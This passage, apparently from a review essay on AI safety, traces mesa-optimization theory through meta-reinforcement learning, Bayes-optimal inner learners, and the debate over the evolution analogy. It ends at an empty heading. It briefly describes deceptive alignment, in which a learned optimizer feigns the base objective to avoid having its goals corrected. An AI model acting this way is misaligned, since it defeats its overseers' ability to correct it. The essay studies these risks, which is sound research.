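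These arguments are about programs, circuits, ideal agents and animals, and none of them depends on anyone having trained a recurrent network that learns from reward.

### The definition of a mesa-optimizer

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) connected the worry more closely to machine learning. They replaced the word "daemon", which they considered misleading and too suggestive of human beings, with "mesa-optimizer". They explain that "mesa" is Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above".

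"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because it does no searching itself and only results from its designer's search.

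Ordinary training meets the definition, because gradient descent searches through possible weights and improves them by some measure. Gradient descent is the base optimizer, and its measure is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. If the trained network also meets the definition, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

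By this standard the tally for the two-lever machine is a bottle cap, since it compares no alternatives.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a system's behavioural objective as the objective an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Every system has one, even the bottle cap, whose behavioural objective might just be to act like a bottle cap. Inferring a goal from a network's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the network uses that goal to choose its actions. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

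The programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training keeps whichever mesa-objective leads to good scores on the training data. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on that data but not everywhere, and robustly aligned if the two agree across all kinds of situations. The inner alignment problem is to bring the mesa-objective into line with the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is to bring the base objective into line with what the programmers intended.

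Their example of pseudo-alignment is a maze in which every door is red during training. The agent gets a reward under

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise,

but in these mazes it would get exactly the same rewards under

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may walk to a door, walk just as skilfully to a red object, or get lost. If it heads for a red object, its ability to find its way has carried over to the new maze but its objective has not. That combination makes pseudo-alignment dangerous, since an agent that merely gets lost does little harm.

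The example illustrates the mismatch better than it illustrates mesa-optimization. An agent that steers towards red without planning would fail the test in the same way. The maze test can show that training produced the wrong behaviour for blue doors, but finding out whether the agent searches through possible plans would require looking inside it.

### Why training might favour inner search

Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so a trained system can play it perfectly without being a mesa-optimizer. The best chess programs use search code written by humans to look through possible moves as they play, because nobody can store a good reply to every position in advance. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how varied the task is, and they offer a small model of this.

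The model measures optimization in bits. Each bit cuts the set of policies still under consideration in half. Suppose an environment comes in several versions, or instances, and each one needs a completely different policy. The amount of inner optimization that gives the best result is then

x* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ],  with P − f(x) ≥ 0

where

- N is the number of instances
- P is the total optimization, in bits, that the base optimizer can apply during training
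- x is the optimization that the trained network itself applies in whichever instance it faces
- f(x) is what the base optimizer must spend to produce a network capable of x bits
- argmaxₓ means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible.

The base optimizer uses f(x) of its P bits to build the inner optimizer and the rest to tune the policy directly. It has to divide the tuning among all N instances, so each gets only (P − f(x))/N bits. The inner optimizer works on one instance at a time and can apply all x bits to it.

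The paper doesn't specify f. If f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, for example, one more bit of inner optimization takes about 2x more bits of training, which would otherwise have added 2x/N bits to each instance. More inner optimization is worthwhile as long as 2x/N is below 1, so the best value of x is N/2, up to a maximum of 100, because f(100) uses all of P.

| Instances (N) | Inner optimization (x*) | Cost of building it | Direct tuning per instance | Total per instance | Inner share |
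|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

With ten instances, the inner optimizer adds little, because direct tuning alone would give each instance 1,000 bits. With a thousand instances, direct tuning alone would give each only 10 bits, and the inner optimizer raises that to 100. With 200 or more instances, the whole budget goes into building the inner optimizer.

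These numbers depend heavily on f. With x², the first few bits of inner optimization take almost none of the base optimizer's bits, which is why a little inner optimization appears even at N = 10. If the base optimizer instead had to use 900 bits first before any inner search worked, inner search wouldn't help until there were more than 60 instances. The paper gives a reason to take such a threshold seriously, which is that gradient descent moves in small steps and mostly keeps changes that help at once, whereas a search algorithm may be useless until much of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability, and the formula doesn't account for it.

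They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and two of its gaps matter for meta-RL. One is that it assumes the network can identify which instance it is in. This holds in chess, where the position is visible on the board, but on the two-lever machine the network's whole task is to find out which instance it faces.

The other gap is that a bit of optimization need not come from a search. On the two-lever machine, the best policy is either always to pull left or always to pull right, depending on the instance. A tally that settles on the correct lever has cut two policies down to one, which is a bit of optimization at run time, and the formula would count this bit toward x. So the model explains reasonably well why training on varied tasks produces networks that adapt on their own, but an argument for mesa-optimizers needs a further reason why the adaptation should take the form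 of search.

Hubinger and colleagues give further reasons why training might produce a learned optimizer. Search generalizes well because it works out an action for each case, including cases that never came up in training. It is also compact, because a general method for finding paths takes less space to describe than a list of every turn through a long maze. A base optimizer biased toward short descriptions might therefore produce a path-finder even if it trains on only that one maze. Training a network to model people could also produce search, because people search and plan, and a network that can represent their reasoning may be able to reuse it.

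Other pressures work against search. Search takes time at every step, so a penalty on running time favours stored rules of thumb. The paper conjectures that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, which restates Christiano's question about daemons. Hubinger and colleagues also observe that many models of the time used far more computation in training than in operation, and expect those models to consist mostly of stored rules.

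### Memory, and a remark about RL²

Hubinger and colleagues also expect recurrent networks to become mesa-optimizers more easily than networks without memory, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. They then consider a more extreme case, a network that keeps its state from one episode to the next and can therefore learn over long periods. They call this architecture "currently completely hypothetical".

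RL² had already done this in 2016, since it keeps its memory through every episode of a trial. The remark may reflect a difference in terms, because Wang and colleagues used "episode" for what Duan and colleagues called a trial. If an episode is the stretch of play that the outer loop scores as a unit, then RL² did clear its memory between episodes, and an agent that never did so was a different proposal. Even so, it is odd that the paper doesn't mention RL² at this point, where it would have been the most relevant example.

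Memory across episodes comes up again in the discussion of deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the base objective and pursues it only to keep training from changing its own objective. Whether this happens may depend on whether the network comes to understand the base objective before the outer loop has corrected the mesa-objective. Memory that lasts across episodes would speed up that understanding without any change to the weights. Hubinger and colleagues describe this analysis as speculative, and the 2016 experiments provide no evidence about it, since those networks had no way to represent their own training.

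### Where the paper cites meta-RL

The paper by Duan and colleagues first appears in a footnote to the definition of a mesa-optimizer. The footnote gives examples of neural networks that optimize. TreeQN runs a tree search as part of estimating an action's value, and Universal Planning Networks plan by gradient descent. Humans built the optimization into both. To argue that training could produce it instead, Hubinger and colleagues cite the paper by Duan and colleagues and one in which Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent network to produce another network's weight updates. They say these papers demonstrate that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. A sufficiently expressive network might then learn an entire planning agent, including the steps of its search.

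The word "demonstrate" is too strong for RL² under the paper's own definition, which requires a search and a represented objective. Duan and colleagues measured how much reward their network collected. They didn't look for either feature, and whether a system has them can't be established from its scores.

The related-work section is more careful. It presents both meta-RL papers as examples of meta-learning that tries to use mesa-optimization, and it reports their results as what the researchers "claim". It says Wang and colleagues claim that their network implements its own optimization procedure, on the grounds that a network able to handle very different environments without retraining must have its own internal *learning* procedure. This reasoning moves from learning to optimization. The claim follows if every learning procedure counts as optimization, but the tally is a way of learning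 which lever is good and would not count.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this kind of research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any that existed, which stops short of claiming that it had produced one. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that mesa-optimization will mainly occur in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also point out that people would have trouble recognizing mesa-optimization in an existing network, because they could see little of what happened inside one and had no precise general definition of "optimizer".

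The meta-RL papers serve as a partial existence proof, not as a premise of the argument. Without the citations, the definitions, the red-door maze, the toy model and the analysis of deception would be unchanged. The footnote would lose one of its two pieces of evidence that training can put an optimizing procedure into a recurrent network, but it would still have the work of Andrychowicz and colleagues. The meta-RL papers show that a slow outer process can produce a fast inner learner. They leave open whether that learner searches, and neither group tested whether it could have an objective that differs from the reward.

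It is a little surprising that "Risks from Learned Optimization" doesn't use the meta-reinforcement learning results more. Its main conditions for mesa-optimization include varied tasks and memory, and in 2018 Wang and colleagues had already listed a recurrent network and a series of related tasks among their conditions for an inner learner. Wang and colleagues also had results that could have tested parts of the argument, such as networks that transferred well or badly depending on the slot machines used in training. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately argued from theory because they thought that current systems would show mesa-optimization only in an artificial setup.

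### Meta-optimization and mesa-optimization

The meta-RL agents fit both "meta-optimization" and "mesa-optimization", though the terms look like opposites. In meta-optimization, the task is to produce a good optimizer, as when an engineer builds a system to tune gradient descent. In mesa-optimization, the task can be anything, and the trained model ends up optimizing because this helps with the task.

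Duan and colleagues wanted a network that learns, and they chose the tasks, the inputs and the lifetime of the memory to produce one, so the work is meta-optimization by intention. But the outer loop contained no instruction to learn, and the network came to learn because learning raised the return. Hubinger and colleagues therefore describe the work as meta-learning by way of mesa-optimization. MAML is not mesa-optimization, because humans write its inner gradient step.

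One of the paper's two safety problems is unintended optimization, where a system optimizes although its programmers never meant it to. The bandit and maze agents are weak evidence for this, since their designers wanted an inner learner and set up the training to produce one. The navigation agent of Mirowski and colleagues is better evidence, because its designers had not described it as a meta-learner and Wang and colleagues recognized it as one afterwards. Even in that case, the unintended result was learning, which may or may not involve search.

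### The evolution analogy and Byrnes's objection

The argument has relied on evolution as an example in which the inner goals clearly differ. Hubinger and colleagues treat natural selection as a base optimizer whose objective is genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out rules that selection has tuned. Human brains search and plan, which lets people do things that selection never tested, such as building computers, and people mostly don't care how common their genes become. Hubinger and colleagues warn in a footnote that the analogy won't survive close scrutiny, and offer it as an illustration and "to some extent, an existence proof".

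Others leaned on it harder, and in 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) He takes the analogy to make three claims together:

- An automated outer process will find an inner algorithm.
- The outer process will do most of the real design work, so that the programmers can't say how the result learns anything.
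- The inner algorithm will be the AGI by itself, with the outer process switched off. People, after all, don't answer a hard question by waiting for their descendants to evolve.

Byrnes accepts that any AGI might fit two of these claims but doubts that one will fit all three. He would compare evolution to engineers, the human genome to the source code they write, learning during a person's life to the training of a model, and an adult's thinking to the trained model.

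Part of his case is historical. The Wright brothers designed their aircraft after studying soaring birds, rather than by breeding thousands of generations of flying machines, and humans have written nearly every learning algorithm in use. He thinks this is because automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognizes trucks. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few general principles. If testing a candidate meant letting it build an understanding of the world from scratch, one test could take weeks or more than a year, and the outer process would get too few results to design anything.

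Byrnes argues that if the outer process instead supplied the knowledge in advance, the inner algorithm would have little reason to learn. A model that already knows what is in a biology textbook can pass the quiz without reading it. He also expects an inner algorithm of this kind to run very slowly, because a plain LSTM would have to imitate a tree search by multiplying matrices.

Commenters challenged several of these points. One mentioned a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at a well-known learning rule designed by humans. Byrnes answered that the researchers had made sure the rule was among the options, and that the search had supplied at most 104 bits of the design. Another commenter expected that a well-chosen architecture could run almost any useful algorithm with far less than ten times the normal computation. Others pointed to GPT-3, a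 large language model from 2020, which improves at a task when its input contains examples, by a method that no human wrote. Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but he didn't think this kind of learning would be enough for AGI without further changes to the weights, partly because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at a time.

The 2016 agents complicate Byrnes's argument. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on meta-learning, describes the field as adjusting a few settings of human-designed algorithms, which fits some of the work but not RL². Nobody wrote its rule for exploring a bandit or could read that rule from the trained weights, so the agent satisfies the first two of his claims on a small scale. He allows for exceptions but says they haven't produced leading results, and RL² did do worse than the human-designed Gittins method on the largest bandit.

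His puzzle about the textbook also has an answer in meta-RL. If a fact changes in every trial, the weights can't store it, so the inner algorithm has to learn it. This is why the levers swap at random. The method works for lever positions and maze layouts but would be harder to apply to biology, which stays the same from one trial to the next.

Byrnes's objection is about how people will build AGI, but he expects very difficult inner alignment problems whichever way they do it.

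### Pope's objection, and whether humans are a failure

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, has argued more directly that evolution is poor evidence about goals. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by shaping a learning process and a reward system in the brain, from which each person's values developed through experience. Training a network changes the network's own computations, so Pope thinks that learning within a human life is the closer comparison. There are also billions of human lives to study, while humans evolved only once.

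He adds that evolution could not have made early humans value genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued that evolution must pass its design through DNA, which can carry only limited information, and that early humans saw nothing from which they could have inferred that DNA exists. By contrast, gradient descent sets every weight directly, and a network's inputs may contain plenty of information about its base objective.

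This weakens the inference from evolution to AI, but Pope doesn't claim that humans pursue their own reward signal either. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they love. So his preferred comparison still has a gap between the training signal and the learned goals. He sees this gap as milder, because what people value is closely related to what they found rewarding earlier in life.

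Some writers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's inner learning process suddenly improves much faster than training could improve it, as human culture outran biological evolution. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope attributes the human jump to a peculiarity of evolution. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and only small genetic changes carried over. Progress sped up enormously once people could pass on what they knew. Pope argues that training a network has no such waste to remove, because gradient descent already keeps what it learns from one step to the next.

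*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope takes this too far, because explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence for everything else, and the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Other defenders use evolution only to show that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it. One example is enough to show that, and Pope's objections don't refute it, though they do count against treating the human case as a forecast.

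*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the example itself, arguing that a species of billions is an enormous success if the objective is the number of copies of human genes. This is a fair point about the results so far, but a pseudo-aligned species would also have done well so far. The relevant evidence is how people act when their own goals conflict with spreading their genes, and contraception suggests that they often choose their own goals.

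### Meta-RL as a precedent

The two precedents cover different parts of the argument:

| | Human evolution | Memory-based meta-RL, as of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer process changes | DNA, which shapes the brain indirectly | The network's weights |
| Can the inner learner observe the outer objective? | Early humans could not | It receives the reward at every step |
| Does the inner learner search? | People plan, at least some of the time | Unknown; simpler rules could explain the results |
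| Does its goal differ from the outer objective? | Apparently yes | Nobody had tested this |
| Can researchers repeat the process? | No | Yes, with other tasks, rewards and starting weights |

Meta-RL is clearly a better model than evolution of how an inner learner could arise in an AI system. It uses the same kind of training as AI systems, its outer loop adjusts the network's weights directly rather than through DNA, and researchers can freeze those weights to see what each level does. It also avoids Pope's complaint about levels, because both loops run within a single life in the theory that Wang and colleagues propose for the brain.

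In 2019, the meta-reinforcement learning results provided no precedent for conflicting goals. Whether an agent has a fixed goal of its own is also harder to settle here than in the case of evolution, because the agent receives its reward as an input. It could in principle carry a fixed goal in its weights, or it could use the input as information about what to pursue in the current task. Both kinds of agent would earn the same reward in training, but they would behave differently if someone changed the reward input or put a red object where the door should be. An experimenter with a trained network can run these tests in an afternoon, which isn't possible for someone arguing from evolution.

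## 2019 to 2020: what the inner learner computes

In May 2019, a month before "Risks from Learned Optimization" came out, a large DeepMind group that included Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick published a theory of what inner learners compute, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega et al., 2019). The paper argues that training a network with memory on randomly drawn tasks pushes it towards the Bayes-optimal strategy for those tasks. This strategy does best on average, given how often each task comes up and everything observed so far.

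### Where the Bayesian weights come from

The argument is simplest for prediction. Suppose each task is a single lever with a payoff rate θ, which the program draws from a distribution P(θ), called the prior. The network receives the results one at a time, but never θ itself. Before each result, it outputs the probability that the lever will pay a coin. After each result, the program adds a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that result.

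Over a whole sequence x, these losses add up to −log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the network gave to the entire sequence. The average loss over all levers and all sequences is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σₓ P(x|θ) [−log π(x)]

The network's output can't depend on θ, so one can sum over θ first:

−Σₓ P(x) log π(x),  with P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x|θ)

This is smallest when π(x) = P(x), by a standard result in information theory. The ideal network therefore predicts with a mixture of all possible levers.

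This sounds like a fixed average, but it adapts. Dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of a shorter one gives the prediction for the next result:

π(xₜ | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(xₜ | θ)

The weight P(θ | past) is the posterior, the probability of θ given the results so far. It is proportional to P(θ) P(past | θ), so a lever gains weight when it makes the observed results likely.

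Nobody has to program this update, because the training data already reflect it. If 1,000 levers have payoff rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 500 of them will pay on the first pull, mostly those with high payoff rates. About 333 of those 500 will pay again on the second pull. A network that simply learns how often a second payoff follows a first will arrive at 2/3, the same answer Bayes' rule gives. Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered. The network does the computationally demanding part of the inference during training and afterwards only has to apply the result.

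With a uniform prior, the correct probability that the next pull pays a coin, after s coins and f empty pulls, is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The order of the results doesn't matter, so the two counts are a belief state. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM of 20 cells on sequences of ten coin tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The points formed a lattice much like a grid of the two counts, with a step in one direction for heads and in another for tails.

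### From predictions to choices

In prediction tasks, the program can train on the correct answer. Choosing levers is harder because the best policy is unknown when training begins. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to handle this, which produce different inner learners.

If the training program knows the best action for each task, it can train the network to imitate an expert who knows the task. The network must choose the actions while the expert only grades them, because the expert's own actions would reveal the task. The network then learns Thompson sampling, which could never learn to pull the arm that reveals the best one in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit.

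Training on reward instead leads to the Bayes-optimal policy. In one version, the network estimates the return that will follow each action. It acts at random at first, then takes the action with the highest estimate more often as its estimates improve.

This policy has an older description. The trick is to make the player's belief part of the situation. A player who doesn't know the payoff rates still knows which belief each possible result would lead to. The unknown machine therefore becomes a known, though much larger, decision problem, in which each pull moves the player from one belief b to another belief b′. The value of a belief, V(b), is the best expected return from there on:

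V(b) = maxₐ Σᵣ P(r | b, a) [ r + γ V(b′) ]

Here a is the lever, r the payoff and γ the discount factor. In his doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) studied ways to compute solutions to such problems, which he called Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes.

The equation accounts for what a pull may reveal through its effect on later rewards, so it includes no separate bonus for exploring. Suppose the left lever is known to pay a coin 55% of the time, and the right lever's rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With one pull remaining, the left lever is better, with an expected 0.55 coins against 0.5. With two pulls remaining, pulling left twice earns an expected 1.10 coins. Pulling right first earns an expected 0.5, and the second pull then earns an expected 2/3 from staying on the right if the first pull paid, or 0.55 from switching to the left if it didn't.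 The total is about 1.108 coins, so starting on the right is slightly better, purely because the first result can guide the second pull.

Solving the equation directly is usually infeasible. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (1996), Duff and Barto called the general problem intractable but noted that bandit problems can be solved fairly efficiently with the Gittins index. Meta-RL approximates the solution by playing a very large number of games, without ever writing the equation down.

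### Two arms and two pulls

The smallest interesting case has two arms with independent payoff rates, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a game of two pulls without discounting. The first pull earns 1/2 on average, whichever arm the player takes. The rest follows from the formula for the counts, here written as (coins, empty pulls):

| First pull | Left counts | Right counts | Left now pays | Right now pays | Best second pull |
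|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, coin | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2/3 | 1/2 | Left |
| Left, empty | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 | Right |
| Right, coin | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 2/3 | Right |
| Right, empty | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 | Left |

The best policy stays after a coin and switches after an empty pull. Half the time its second pull earns 2/3, and half the time 1/2, so the average total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 13/12

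Random choice earns 1. A player who knew the better arm from the start would earn 4/3, so using the evidence from one pull achieves a quarter of the possible gain over random choice.

The memory needs four counts to describe the belief fully, but much less to choose an arm. For the second pull, one bit ("left next" or "right next") is enough. A network trained only to choose well could represent "left, coin" and "right, empty" identically, because the left arm is the better choice after both. A network that also outputs a value estimate, as in A2C, must distinguish them, since the next pull is worth 2/3 after "left, coin" and 1/2 after "right, empty".

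The one-bit rule fails in longer games. Suppose the left arm pays twice and then comes up empty, with one pull left. Switching after an empty pull would mean choosing the right arm, but the left arm's expected payoff is still 3/5, while the untried right arm's is 1/2. The memory has to hold something closer to the counts of wins and losses on each arm. There are still far fewer combinations of these four counts than possible histories. Adding up the possibilities before each pull of a 20-pull game gives about 367 billion histories but only 8,855 combinations of counts.

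An ideal memory's contents depend on the prior, which comes from the training tasks. For the machine whose levers pay out 90% and 10% of the time, the memory needed to hold only the number d.

### Comparing networks with the ideal player

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). Vladimir Mikulik had co-written "Risks from Learned Optimization" the year before, though the 2020 paper doesn't cite it.

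The researchers chose 14 tasks whose solutions they could compute. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation, such as a coin toss, a roll of a three-sided die or a number from a bell curve with unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with coins and two with payoffs drawn from bell curves. Each game lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs. Those for prediction had a memory of 64 numbers and trained for 10 million steps, while those for the bandits had a memory of 512 numbers and trained for 100 million.

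Mikulik and colleagues first compared the networks' behaviour with that of ideal players. For predictions, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the correct ones. For bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. Their reference player used Gittins indices, which only approximate the best play in a 20-pull game. Across 500 games and ten training runs per task, they found the networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the ideal players. In the games they plotted, this held for ten steps beyond the length used in training.

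They also followed the networks through training. The ten runs differed early on but ended with the same behaviour, as one would expect if training converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. Networks without recurrent memory did much worse when they received only the last few steps as input. With a window as long as the game, they nearly matched the LSTM on some tasks but levelled off below it on others.

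Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from computer science because behaviour alone can't reveal what the memory holds. One machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be mapped to the first's in a way that preserves both the outputs and the transitions between states. If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

The approximate version of the test worked as follows:

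1. Feed the same observations, or the same actions and rewards, to the network and the ideal player.
2. Compress the network's memory to as many dimensions as the ideal belief state has, which is between two and four. These dimensions held 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks' memories.
3. Train a small separate network to translate one player's states into the other's, and measure the error on 500 new games.
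4. Put the translated state into the other player and check whether it produces the same output.

Translating the network's memory into ideal belief states worked well on both measures. The reverse translation often produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the ideal predictor the same counts, but they may leave the network's memory in two different states, and a translation can't map one ideal state to both. Training doesn't reward a network for merging them. The procedure may add to the error, since it sets all the dimensions beyond the first few to their average.

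For the bandits, the successful direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mikulik and colleagues could also translate the memory of untrained bandit networks into belief states, often about as accurately. They suspect that a large random network gives nearly every history its own memory state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. If the counts can be recovered without training, matching outputs in this direction mostly repeat the earlier finding that the trained network acts like the ideal player. The reverse direction is the more demanding test, and its results were mixed.

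In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), one referee found the main result unsurprising, because training tends to find the best policy if it rewards that policy and the network can express it. This referee was surprised by how many training runs such simple functions needed, and thought "learning to learn" was a grand name for what is probably just learning a better prior. Another referee asked why anyone would expect a different outcome on such easy tasks, and suspected that the imperfect mapping would matter once the tasks changed. NeurIPS's meta-review (2020) expressed doubt that problems with exact solutions resemble the problems people care about.

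The paper's claim that meta-learning will converge to Bayes-optimal behaviour "where possible" is too strong. Convergence with two arms and 20 pulls is little evidence of convergence with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where RL² performed worse than its network was capable of.

### Learning in a different order

If the inner learner approximates Bayesian inference, it should differ from the outer loop in more than speed. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, tested this by comparing the order in which each learns the parts of a problem. He used ordinary networks, which learned a single problem through changes to their weights, and LSTMs that had already trained on many such problems and learned a new one with their weights fixed.

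The first problem was linear regression, in which the output is a matrix times the input. A matrix stretches its input strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and ordinary training learns the strong directions first. The second was fitting a curve made of five waves of different frequencies, where ordinary training learns the low-frequency waves first. The third was a bandit problem with five contexts and five actions, where each context has its own best action. An ordinary network that has learned one context tends to repeat the action it learned there in the others, so it stops trying the alternatives.

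| Problem | Comparison | Ordinary network | Inner learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A direction 50 times weaker | 9 times as long | 1.05 times |
| Curve of five waves | Fifth frequency against first | 6.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Five-context bandit | Last context learned against first | About 400 times | 4.3 times |

The inner learners learned nearly everything at once. Rabinowitz also ran explicit Bayesian inference on the two regression problems and saw the same pattern. This makes sense for the matrix problem, because with two dimensions and almost no noise, two examples are enough to work out the strong and weak directions together. In the bandit problem, most of the remaining delay did not come from interference, since inner learners that handled each context separately still showed a 3.9-fold delay.

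The prior explains the difference. An LSTM that learned one regression problem through its weights still showed the staggered order, which rules out architecture as the cause. The LSTMs with this prior acquired it by training on between 80 million and 2 billion games.

The staggered pattern returned in two of the three problems while the outer loop was still training the inner learner. Half-trained inner learners could fit slow waves but not fast ones, and they confused contexts in the bandit problem. In linear regression the order was reversed, and they learned the weak directions first. Rabinowitz points out that knowing the order of learning matters for safety, because engineers often deploy systems before training has converged, and the order indicates which mistakes to expect.

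### Where networks depart from the Bayesian solution

The theory guarantees an optimal strategy only for the tasks in training. When Rabinowitz's inner learners were given a matrix that stretched its input more than nearly all of those in training, they underestimated the stretch. An inner learner trained only on curves made of the third to fifth frequencies didn't fit other frequencies at all, however clearly the examples showed them. A Bayesian whose prior ruled out those other frequencies would behave in roughly the same way, because evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

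Later work found the same with transformers, the networks behind large language models, which have access to their whole input instead of keeping a recurrent memory. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), small transformers predicted a function's values from examples and a description that was sometimes irrelevant. When descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, the networks came close to the ideal predictor. In the worst case, a description was worth as much to them as 14.3 examples, compared with 16.1 for the ideal predictor. Networks trained on descriptions that were relevant 90% of the time still gave them a weight of about 0.88 when every description was relevant, and got only 60% of the ideal benefit. The descriptions themselves did not indicate that their reliability had changed.

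Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise from a single endless stream of data, even when engineers haven't chosen the training distribution. A network with finitely many memory states must return to at least one of them repeatedly. If the stream is cut at each return to that state, every piece begins with the same memory but with the source of the data in some hidden state, which acts as the task. This argument shows that the pieces exist, but not that they differ in any way worth learning. Ortega and colleagues warn that what a network learns this way is hard to control, and they call possible undesirable results an open problem in AI safety.

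Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best possible solution. Capacity is another limit, because the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with the length of the game if the task has no regularities that let different histories share a belief state.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports cases where training fell short. RL² came close to the Bayes-optimal return on a two-armed bandit, but its memory again failed the reverse translation. RL² did not reach the optimal return on the hardest version of a task with noisy clues about a tiger's location, while a network with an added prediction module came close. Reward alone seems a weak signal for learning a good belief state when the evidence is noisy.

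Architecture may matter too. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) offers a proof that one family of recurrent models approaches the ideal predictor in the limit, and that transformers use their data less efficiently on some tasks. But the proof treats a transformer as fitting a function to the examples in its input, which a trained transformer does not necessarily do.

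Every real network is only an approximation, so the prior it has learned may not match the distribution used in training. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) proposes a method for estimating this prior from a transformer's own predictions, without assuming such a match.

### Belief states without search

A network can be Bayes-optimal without searching through possible future results, even though the equation for V(b) includes all of them. The rule "stay after a coin, switch after an empty pull" earns the full 13/12, and it is fixed and involves no search, like the tally for the two-lever machine.

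Mikulik and colleagues' test can't distinguish a network that applies a stored rule from one that searches within each step. It compares outputs and the states between steps, so both kinds of network could pass equally well. Knowing what a network believes about payoff rates also isn't enough to establish what it pursues.

The NeurIPS referee who complained about the training runs also cited search as a limitation. The function from beliefs to values is smooth and simple for a two-armed bandit, but the function from positions to best moves in chess and Go is not, and the referee thought that these LSTMs could not look ahead as programs for those games do. Researchers can check a network against the exact solution only where they can compute one, and a stored rule tends to work well on those tasks.

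## 2020 to 2023: the dispute over whether inner learning is mesa-optimization

In August 2020, safety researchers began arguing publicly about whether networks like these should count as mesa-optimizers. The argument stemmed from a July episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *#106* (2020). The guest, Matthew Botvinick, by then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, explained meta-RL using the example of a two-armed bandit, a box whose two buttons give out sweets.

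Botvinick recalled that learning with frozen weights had seemed almost magical when his group first noticed it. He said engineers have to design most kinds of meta-learning, but this kind happens on its own when a system with memory is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. He thought nobody could prevent it under those conditions.

Adam Scholl, who said he didn't work in machine learning, wrote up the interview and the 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex for alignment researchers. He took Botvinick to mean that learning algorithms which produce other learning algorithms are a strong attractor, meaning that many training processes end up there whether or not anyone intends it. He called the results a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that the attractor is strong.

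If the brain works this way, people should suffer from inner alignment failures, so he was puzzled that these rarely kill anyone. The best candidate he could think of for a fatal one was anorexia. A commenter replied that such failures needn't look like malfunctions. An inner process with its own goals would still have reason to keep the body alive, so the failure might only show up as people pursuing a wider range of goals than their genes can explain.

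### Shah's objection

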